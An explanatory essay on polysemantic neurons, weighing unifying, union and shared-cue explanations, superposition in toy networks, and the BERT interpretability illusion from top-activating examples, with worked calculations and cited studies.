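# Unifying explanations of polysemantic neurons and the risk of confirmation bias

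## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and how they get explained

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several kinds of input with no evident connection. The best-known example is 4e:55, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. People who see those pictures side by side can easily think of something cats and cars have in common, but that doesn't show that the network uses the similarity. Finding out whether it does is a task for interpretability research, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks.

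### From a number to a label

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is the neuron's activation on that input. Researchers say a neuron is firing when its activation is high.

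The word "neuron" has two meanings in image networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the picture and so produce a map of activations. Some researchers use it only for one position in the map and call the whole map a channel, but many call the channel itself a neuron. 4e:55 is a neuron in the second sense.

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and the simplest kind of direction is a single neuron. A network's features (the properties of the input that it represents) need not line up with single neurons. For this reason, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses directions as the basic unit of its account, though for convenience it discusses individual neurons most of the time.

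To find out what a neuron does, a researcher usually runs a large dataset through the network and looks at the few inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, called the top-activating examples. The researcher then guesses what these examples share and writes down a phrase such as "dog heads". A second method, feature visualization, starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation.

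Labels can change quickly at this stage. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit in an earlier layer of the same network whose optimized picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the researchers generated several pictures made to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upward, so they changed the label to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly fit the new label, and one of them was a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

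Labelling methods usually produce one short description per neuron, and some researchers think this is a mistake. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticizes these methods for enforcing a single description, which yields vague generalizations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" (having one meaning), but that fires for a very mixed set of concepts.

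### Three accounts of the same unit

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called the different kinds of input that fire one neuron its "facets". One neuron in a late layer of their image network fired for turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Wherever they started the optimization, it produced much the same picture, something like a turtle wearing goggles. Heat maps of the pixels responsible for the firing picked out the outlines of these objects. Nguyen and colleagues offered three explanations without choosing between them. The neuron might respond to the objects themselves, it might respond to a roughly circular outline that vaguely resembles goggles, or it might be one small part of a code spread over many neurons, with no readable meaning of its own.

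Most disputes about many-faceted units come down to a choice between three accounts:

- A unifying explanation claims that one concept covers all the facets. For 4e:55 it might be sleekness.
- A union explanation claims that the unit responds to a list of separate things with nothing relevant in common. The usual reason for expecting such units is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons.
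- A shared-cue explanation claims that the facets have some simple surface property in common, such as a shape or a word, and that this property does the work.

The three explanations can fit the images that prompted them equally well, but they predict different responses to untested inputs. If a unifying concept is right, the unit should fire for other things that fall under it, including things unlike any known facet, and stay quiet for members of a known facet that lack the unifying quality. If the union account is right, the unit fires for the listed things whether or not they have that quality, and does not fire for new things that only share it. If the unit responds to a shared cue, it should fire wherever the cue appears, and removing the cue should quiet it even when the object stays the same.

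The union account is also weak here, because its supporters can explain an unexpected result by adding another item to the list. Evidence can count against the account only if the list is fixed in advance.

A shared cue and a unifying concept are easy to confuse when explaining a neuron. *Shiva's Right Foot's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, describes a neuron in GPT2-XL that fires for cooking instructions and for passages from erotic stories. The note offers the word "cream" as the main link between the two, which is a shared cue. It also presents the neuron as evidence that the model ties food and sex together in a "generalized hedonistic concept", which is a unifying explanation and a far bigger claim. The two explanations predict different responses. If the neuron responds to the word, it should fire little for a roast potato recipe and a lot for a paragraph about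 face cream. If it responds to the concept, it should fire for a description of a hot bath after a long walk. The note reports no test of these predictions.

Tests of this kind are interventions, which deliberately change an input or an activation inside the network to see what happens. In *TinyEmo* (2024), the ten images that most strongly activated one neuron were mostly of babies and cats, and the researchers noticed that the mouths were open. When they edited a picture of a cat to close its mouth, the activation fell from 3.29 to 1.84. The mouth therefore probably matters, but more than half of the activation remained without it, so *TinyEmo* treats the open mouth as one influence among others. The test also used only one edited picture, so it can't rule out that some other change to the cat's face would have lowered the activation just as much.

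### Is 4e:55 a sleekness detector?

The sleekness idea comes from AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, which uses it to show how to check for a hidden common property. If 4e:55 represented sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. It is easier to forget that a boxy, upright old car should activate the neuron weakly or not at all, even when seen from the front.

It helps to put a shared-cue rival next to it. Suppose someone proposed that the neuron fires for two bright round spots side by side, which would cover both eyes and headlights. (It does badly on cat legs, but people forgive that sort of thing in an idea they like.) The three accounts then make these predictions:

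| New input | Sleekness | A list: cat faces, cat legs, car fronts | Two bright round spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body of a snake | Fires | Quiet | Quiet |
| A boxy old car from the front | Quiet | Fires | Fires |
| The face of a fluffy owl | Quiet | Quiet | Fires |
| A sleek cat with its eyes shut | Fires | Fires | Quiet |

Four kinds of picture would be enough to roughly distinguish the explanations, and none of them needs to be among the neuron's top-activating examples.

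AISafety.info states that researchers have run similar experiments on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them, but it doesn't name any such experiment. Neither *Feature Visualization* nor *Zoom In* reports showing 4e:55 a set of sleek objects, though both offer another kind of evidence.

Olah and colleagues firmly reject the idea that the neuron responds to "some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars. Their evidence is a set of feature visualizations that show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They made these images with the technique that had changed an interpretation from "dog heads" to "fur texture". It optimizes several images together and penalizes similarity between them, so the images may show all the different things a unit responds to.

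Optimized pictures are better evidence than photographs because everything in them is there because it served the objective, whereas a photograph of a cat also contains whatever else was in the room. If the neuron detected sleekness, one would expect the penalty to drive the pictures towards varied sleek things. Instead, they showed recognizable parts of cars and cats, including whiskers and fur, which cars do not have.

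The verdict deserves a little less confidence than it was given. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure towards variety can put unrelated things into the pictures, and gives eyes as an example. The list of the neuron's facets has also changed. In 2017 it included cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, but by 2020 the fox faces had been dropped and cat legs added. "Cat face" may be too narrow a name for the face facet.

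The standard of proof was also lower than the one Olah and colleagues set elsewhere in the same article, where they give seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Besides optimized pictures and dataset examples, they drew artificial curves at many angles and rotated real images to check that as one detector stopped firing, the next started. They also read a curve-detecting method off the incoming weights, checked that later units use the output as expected, and rebuilt the detectors by setting the weights by hand. They recommend all seven as a general toolkit, but for 4e:55 they cite only the pictures. The union account is still much the best supported of the three for this neuron, but a direct test of sleekness would be easy and would strengthen the argument.

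### Many-sided or merely mixed

Many neurons that respond to things that look quite different are not polysemantic. A final-layer neuron that represents "grocery store" has to fire for rows of apples, a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by generating a separate picture for each. This isn't puzzling because the training labels supply the unifying concept, but hidden neurons have no such labels.

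Olah and colleagues call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several different cases, and polysemantic if those cases are unrelated. Their example of a truly multifaceted unit is one that detects dog heads from any angle. The network builds it from two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers and then feed into the same neuron. They call this "unioning over cases".

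So the dog-head detector is itself wired as a union, since the network handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately and joins them at the end. We count it as one detector because both cases are dog heads, which depends on dogs and on what people consider one kind of thing at least as much as on the network. Finding separate machinery for each facet therefore cannot by itself show that a unit is polysemantic. Someone also has to judge that the facets are unrelated, and that judgement can be wrong.

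A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a hypothetical example of a unit that tracks entropy and an observer who has never heard of entropy. The observer notices that the unit's activation rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separated gases mix. The observer concludes that the unit is polysemantic, not knowing that both changes increase entropy.

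*Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post by the same author as the note on the cooking neuron, takes this line much further, arguing that apparent polysemanticity in language models is often one abstract idea with many instances. A culture with separate words for a pedestrian gate and a vehicle gate might find the English word "gate" polysemantic, though English speakers see a single core meaning. The post reports finding hardly any neurons in GPT2-XL that mix unrelated things. But that impression comes from reading what fires each neuron and finding an idea that fits, and a reader who is good at finding such ideas would form the same impression whether or not the model used them.

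*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, gives a more recent and stricter definition. A neuron is polysemantic if, for two distinct concepts, inputs belonging to each produce a large activation, and interventions on those activations change the model's behaviour in ways tied to both. To test 4e:55, a researcher would turn the neuron down while the network processes a tabby and check whether the scores for "cat" categories fall, then do the same with a sports car and the car categories. If only the cat scores fell, later layers might not use the neuron's firing for cars.

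The second condition excludes facets that don't affect the output. It does less for the entropy problem, which still depends on what counts as two distinct concepts. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may have concepts for which people have no description. If one such concept covered both facets, they would count as one concept. But Barez and colleagues also warn that a coherent human reading of a feature does not show that the model uses the feature that way.

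### Explanations that arrive after the evidence

Unifying explanations of polysemantic neurons can suffer from two problems, post hoc explanation and confirmation bias. A post hoc explanation is constructed after seeing the observations it explains, so its fit to those observations doesn't test it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, notice and give weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Someone who thinks of sleekness while looking at images of cats and cars has a post hoc explanation, and confirmation bias enters when they go back to the images and notice how sleek they all are.

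Brain research gives some idea of how much this could matter. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman et al., 2026) used models of brain responses to look for brain regions that represent particular concepts. It compared images containing a concept with edited versions that removed only that concept, and also tested images of things that merely tend to accompany it. It reports that without these checks, a large fraction of its findings would have been false positives. Researchers make the same inference about neurons in image classifiers when they conclude that a neuron represents something because it fires in response to it, although brain regions differ from these neurons.

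A fair estimate of how often unifying explanations survive testing requires cases where someone stated the explanation before testing it and the test could have refuted it. It also requires neurons that researchers dismissed as incoherent but that later turned out to have a single meaning. These are harder to collect, because researchers have little reason to return to a neuron they have dismissed.

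## Why one neuron can serve several unrelated features

InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains 4e:55, also has a neuron that detects cars. It is two layers earlier, in mixed4c, and responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a dedicated car neuron. Confusion between cars and dogs can't explain the mixture, because the network had already detected cars separately. Olah and colleagues gave this as an example of superposition, and suggested that sharing frees neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

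That was an interpretation of one circuit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) later produced the effect on purpose in networks small enough to inspect completely. They knew every feature in the data because they had generated the data themselves.

### Storing more features than there are neurons

The toy network's input, x, is a list of numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature's value is zero when it is absent and a random number between 0 and 1 when it is present. Features are sparse if they are rarely present. Elhage and colleagues argue that many real features are sparse. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

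The network has to pass these numbers through a layer with fewer neurons than there are features, and then recover them. The narrow layer's activations are h = Wx, where W is a table of weights with one column per feature. A feature's column is its direction in the layer. To recover the features, the network applies the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, adds a constant b (the bias) for each feature, and turns negative results into zero, an operation known as ReLU. The whole network is therefore

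x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x.

The entry of WᵀW for a pair of features is the overlap between their directions, which is zero if they are at right angles. If "cat" and "car" overlap by 0.3, an input with only a cat in it produces a false car reading of 0.3. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must either go unrecorded or interfere with the others.

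For a network without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the error that training reduces is roughly

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction. The sum on the left shrinks as more features get directions of full length, and the sum on the right grows as those directions overlap. Such a network never gains by storing more features than it has neurons. The ReLU changes this because it erases negative interference, which then costs nothing as long as only one feature is present.

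In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. The neuron's activation is feature A minus feature B, so +1 means A, −1 means B, and 0 means neither. The network makes an error only when both features are present, because they cancel out and it outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the average error is 2p². If the network stored only A and always output 0 for B, its average error would be p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. For features that are present 5% of the time, the average error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

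### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two neurons. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing toward the corners of a pentagon.

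Suppose the features are cats, cars, trumpets, snow and bridges, in that order around the pentagon. Each feature's direction has length 1 and is 72 degrees from the next. A feature's weight on neuron 1 is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that neuron's axis. The table gives these weights with the cat direction on the axis, and after turning the pentagon 36 degrees clockwise.

| Feature | Angle at first | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight after the turn |
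|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0° | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 72° | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Trumpets | 144° | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Snow | 216° | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Bridges | 288° | 0.31 | −0.31 |

Before the rotation, neuron 1 looks like a cat neuron that responds weakly to cars and bridges. Afterward, it responds equally to cats and cars. The rotation preserves the angles between features, so WᵀW and the network's output stay exactly the same. A researcher who looked at the rotated neuron would see equal responses to cats and cars and might well propose sleekness as the explanation. That explanation would be false by construction, because the features are independent random numbers and their names are only labels.

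If an input contains only a cat, at strength 1, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are 1 for cats, 0.31 for cars and bridges, and −0.81 for trumpets and snow. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the network still outputs 0.31 each for car and bridge. A bias of −0.31 removes both but also cuts the cat reading to 0.69. Lengthening all the directions restores it. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the cat reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and the car reading is 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45, which is zero. However, faint signals also disappear, so a cat at strength 0.3 now gives a reading of zero. Trained networks have a slight negative bias as a compromise.

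The arrangement can fail badly when two features occur together. With these weights, an input with a cat and a trumpet at full strength gives a reading of zero for both, and a reading of 0.45 for a car, whose direction lies between theirs. Sparsity matters because it makes such overlaps rare. Two or more features coincide in about 2% of inputs if each is present 5% of the time, but in 81% if each is present half the time.

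Interference is usually much smaller in a large network. In a layer with a thousand neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neuron must still carry at least two, because every feature needs some weight on at least one neuron.

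### From toy networks to real ones

The pentagon can turn freely because no axis in its layer is better than another. Most layers that people study neuron by neuron apply a ReLU or similar function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested whether features would still share neurons under this condition by training networks with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on each neuron. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, three features each had their own neuron and another three shared the remaining two. Between 5% and 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. One network can therefore contain both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, so finding a neuron that detects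 only dog heads is no evidence that its neighbour has a single meaning.

This version of the network did not need the ReLU on its neurons and tended to bypass it where possible, so it is a weak model of a real layer. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over from any of their toy models to real networks.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat sharing as dividing a limited resource, which they call capacity. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others uses one whole dimension, while each feature in the pentagon uses two fifths. In their model, as Shi and colleagues explain, the most important features get a whole dimension and the least important get nothing. Those in between share dimensions, as long as features are rare but strong when they occur. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026)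 finds a similar range of outcomes in the original toy network, which may store a few features without overlap, more with overlap while still dropping some, or all of them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, call superposition "the norm in widely deployed architectures". Their simplest evidence is that networks have more outputs than dimensions to represent them. The image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 categories using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using 4,096, so the directions for these outputs can't all be at right angles. This is solid evidence about the last step of the network, where the features are known, but nobody has a list of features to count in the middle layers, where most of the puzzling neurons are.

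*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared words confound measurements of superposition in language models. Mentions of a river bank and a savings bank may activate the same neurons simply because they share a cue, the word "bank".

### Sharing without a shortage

A neuron can also respond to unrelated features in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues start with two features at right angles, one on each of two neurons, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron is now polysemantic, responding to both features with weights of about 0.71 in magnitude, but there is no superposition. The features still don't interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers them perfectly.

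*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50 to this kind of change of axes. One fires for lipstick and wild boars, another for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and a third for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clocks and combination locks both have round, numbered dials, but that doesn't explain the birds. Turned axes would produce neurons like these, but so would superposition, and a list of what each neuron responds to can't show which it was. ResNet50 also applies a ReLU to these neurons, so its axes are less arbitrary than the explanation requires.

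A network need not represent features as directions. It could in principle store one feature in the first decimal place of an activation and another in the second, so that 0.37 meant a value of 3 for the first feature and 7 for the second. The activation would rise with either feature, and no change of axes would separate them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that nonlinear codes like this are generally inefficient for neural networks.

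Some neurons respond to several features because of the calculation the network has to do. A network that multiplies x by y can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons responding to x + y. Such a neuron fires when either input is large, so someone who varied one input at a time would list two features. These features are related, because the network uses the sum as a single quantity.

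A neuron can also come to serve unrelated features by chance. A network starts with random weights, so each feature has a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that training can amplify these small differences. A penalty that favours few active neurons shrinks a feature's weaker connections until only the strongest remains. If dogs and aeroplanes both start with their strongest connection to the same neuron, that neuron can end up representing both, even while other neurons go unused. Noise in the neurons' activity can have a similar effect.

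A simple count gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. With n features and m neurons, two given features favour the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. About half of these collisions last, because two features don't interfere if one pushes the neuron's activation up and the other pushes it down. That leaves about n²/4m shared neurons, which is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons, and 4 for the same features and 4,096 neurons. Simulations agreed well with the formula, but their training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron had no drawback. Features that sometimes occur together would create pressure during training to separate them.

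*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents chance as an addition to the superposition account, and both may operate in the same network.

### Features that occur together

The pentagon's features were independent, but real features seldom are. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures, and so do windows and doors. Elhage and colleagues found that such relations strongly affect which features share neurons. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where they interfere little with each other. Features that do occur together tend to be at right angles if there is room, and to point in similar directions if there isn't.

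When a network has very few neurons for its features, features that occur together merge. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two neurons and three pairs of features, in which the members of a pair were always present or absent together. When features were present less than 5% of the time, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As features became more common, the pairs collapsed one by one, each into a single direction, and above about 25% all three had collapsed. The network represents roughly how much of a collapsed pair is present, but not which member. Calling the members unrelated would be odd, but they need not be examples of one concept.

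Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of more than a million blocks of Wikipedia text, then trained a network to compress that record through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. Words that often appear together can get similar directions, and the interference between them can be useful. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to mention Christmas, so a little leakage between the two words makes the network's output for "Christmas" more accurate. The network could hardly recover "Beatles" when it was the only input, but the surrounding words improved the output for "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

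The months of the year formed a circle in this layer, because January appears in passages with February and December more often than with August. The network also grouped words by topic, most clearly when the layer was very narrow or when training penalized large weights.

In such a network, a direction that responds to "December" will tend to respond to "January" and "Christmas" as well, because words that share passages have similar directions. The training task involved only individual words, but someone who read the direction's top-activating examples could reasonably call it a winter feature, and that label would predict many of its responses. A passage about a snowy July in New Zealand could help to distinguish the two explanations. A winter feature should fire for it, whereas "July" is opposite "December" on the circle and should lower the activation.

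*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between features that rarely or never occur together, from structural interference, between features that share a space because their relationship matters. In its example, the features of a hand game share one space, and the features of a coin share another at right angles to it. Methods that extract features one by one return these five features as separate directions and lose the grouping.

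The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a layer's activations into separate features. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), they mix features that are often present together, even if the features are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81% of them, which is often enough for the autoencoder to mix them.

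Training data can also make the same grouping appear in different networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks several times and altered inputs to fool them. With uncorrelated data, an input altered to fool one network fooled another only 5% of the time. With strongly correlated data, it did so 98% of the time, because the networks had arranged their features in much the same way. So if two networks have neurons with the same facets, the training data may be enough to explain the match, and the match isn't good evidence for a unifying concept.

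Sometimes items that seem unrelated do have a property in common. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, and showed it each pair only once, so that no two cities were associated in the data. The network developed internal directions for the cities' map coordinates. When they kept only those directions, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed them, it fell to 22%. A unit whose activation rose with distance west would fire for Seattle and San Diego, which might seem unrelated to someone who didn't think of a map. "Far to the west" would be a correct unifying explanation, and the accuracy figures support it in a way that a list of cities could not.

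### The odds before any test

Ordinary training can produce neurons with unrelated facets in several ways, so researchers should consider a union explanation from the start, not only after failing to find a common concept. This also affects how much evidence a fitting concept provides. Suppose, for illustration, that one in four many-faceted neurons has a unifying concept, and that a resourceful researcher can think of a fitting concept for 95% of those neurons and 80% of the rest. Thinking of one then raises the probability that the neuron has a unifying concept only from 25% to 28%.

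Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and chance each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained network. Those measurements would still not show how many supposedly polysemantic neurons respond to features with a connection that people have missed.

The odds that a neuron's facets share a concept also depend on how often those facets appear in the same inputs. If they often appear together, like "December" and "Christmas", co-occurrence is a serious alternative explanation to any proposed concept. If they almost never do, like cat faces and car fronts, they can share a neuron with the least interference. This favours a union of unrelated features, but only slightly, because a dog's head can't face left and right at once either, and those two facets do belong together.

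## How top-activating examples produce convincing but false patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a language model from 2018, to measure how often people find fitting concepts where none exist. They had set out to find meaningful neurons, and in pilot experiments on a single dataset, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings. Many of those meanings disappeared on a second dataset.

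### One neuron, three labels

BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers for each sentence, and neuron 221 is one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and sorted them by this neuron's activation. The questions near the top were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to represent song titles, or perhaps one way of phrasing a question.

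They then tried 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. The top-activating sentences were about a football stadium, an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber, and a record contract for the band Queen, and each began with a date. To decide between the two patterns, they tried sentences from online novels. The top sentences there described characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

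Detecting proper names would not explain all these patterns, even though all nine sentences that the study prints for this neuron contain a name. Names are common throughout Wikipedia, so a name detector should not respond more strongly to sentences that open with a date. A proper test would compare sentences with and without names within each corpus, and the study doesn't include one.

### Neurons against random directions

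To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in all: the Quora questions, the novels and two separate collections from Wikipedia. They picked neurons at random and, for comparison, generated random directions, each a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights. For each neuron or direction, they took the ten highest-scoring sentences from a corpus. They also made sets of ten randomly chosen sentences.

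Two annotators read each set and looked for a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

| Type of set | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
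| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences for random directions (6.89 on average) as for neurons (6.80), and fewer for random sets (5.05). Some patterns were specific, such as Windows 8 or population statistics, while others were as loose as "direct statement of fact".

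Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. That average may be based on fewer than 25 neurons, because the counts for the four corpora add up to 25 sets, and a neuron that annotators saw on all four would be counted four times.

### What finding a pattern is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival is true. When both annotators find a pattern in a set, the likelihood ratio for the set being a neuron's top ten rather than random is 80/14, or about 5.7. Someone who began with even odds that the set was top-activating could then be 85% sure of it.

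That is real evidence that the examples are top-activating, but researchers usually know this already. They want to know whether the neuron represents something in particular, and for that the better comparison is with random directions. The ratio is then 80/82, or 0.98, which would move a 50% probability to 49%, so the pattern is essentially no evidence either way.

A pattern found by a researcher working alone is even weaker evidence. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets. On average, an individual annotator found one in 84% of neuron sets, 91% of random-direction sets and 33% of random sets. One person is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely to find a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences as in random sentences.

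The samples are small and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the study gives no confidence intervals. A rough 95% interval is 61% to 91% for neurons and 66% to 91% for random directions, so neurons could be better or worse than random directions by about 20 percentage points. Results also vary a lot between corpora. On Quora, both annotators found patterns in three of five neuron sets and all ten random-direction sets, while on the novels they found them in three of six neuron sets and two of six random-direction sets. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the rates being equal. If the true rates were 90% for neurons and 70% for random directions, annotators would still find patterns only 1.3 times as often for neurons.

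The counts show that a neuron can't be told apart from an arbitrary mixture of neurons by whether its top sentences form a convincing pattern. They don't show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. A random direction overlaps slightly with many of the features in a layer, so its top sentences may reflect something real too.

### Where the patterns come from

Suppose someone sorts a country's households by latitude and reads about the ten furthest north. All ten may be in the same fishing village. "Fishing" would describe them well, but latitude doesn't measure fishing. In the country next door, the ten northernmost households might herd reindeer.

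Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion in much the same way. Each corpus covers a narrow part of the language, and BERT places similar sentences close together. They also list annotator error as a cause.

A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers that represent the sentence, which is evidence that the corpora are narrow. The sentences that most strongly activate a neuron therefore come from different regions in different corpora. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases, there was no reason to treat either corpus's pattern as the neuron's real meaning. In the other 62%, every sentence in one corpus's top ten activated the neuron more strongly than any in the other's. Pooling those two corpora would have produced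 a tidy list from one and hidden the other's pattern.

They also looked for trends that hold across corpora. They divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency steadily rose or fell from group to group. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% showed the same trend in all four corpora. That is far more than chance would produce, so some of BERT's neurons do track the same words across corpora, but it is only about 6% of the trends found on Quora. Although this test used word counts rather than human labels, it suggests that a pattern found in one corpus usually won't hold in all three others.

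Clustering explains why there is a pattern to find in each corpus. The sentence furthest out in any direction tends to have close neighbours that resemble it and are nearly as far out. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar a direction's top ten sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). But identical distributions would score 1, so both overlaps are small. The result supports clustering as one cause better than it supports the study's conclusion that the patterns arise "primarily" from it.

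A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and one asking for songs like a Noel Gallagher track was in the top ten for 40. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Neuron 221's song questions, with their titles in nested quotation marks, look a lot like these outliers, so the "song title" label may describe Quora's oddest questions more than the neuron. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of the questions.

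One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction on average, and another recorded 1.6. Such differences may explain many of the random sets in which only one person saw a pattern. They can't explain the gap between top-activating and random sets, because the annotators didn't know which kind they were reading.

### Newer models and broader text

Neuron 221 is in a layer without a ReLU on each neuron, so it is less likely than 4e:55 to line up with a single feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) examined comparable neurons in Pythia, a newer family of language models. They had GPT-4 label each neuron from its top examples, then measured how well a second model could predict the neuron's activations from the label. Neurons did no better than random directions. These findings match those for BERT well,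 but they can't simply be extended to units like 4e:55.

A more drastic control is to randomize the whole model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features had automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes along which word it received, so a feature can fire consistently for a word even though the network has learned nothing. *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on one Pythia model and found that the trained version had a slight advantage on the automated score and a much clearer one on most tests that used known concepts. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something, but other measurements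 can provide stronger evidence.

Taking examples from more varied text may reduce the problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights favour one particular next word, such as "only" or "number". The weights are a reason, independent of anyone's reading of examples, to expect each neuron to have a consistent role. The prompts came from the Pile, a large mixture of books, code, academic papers and other text. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, and 37 came from three to five. Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Mixed text also doesn't address clustering, and they looked only at the strongest activations.

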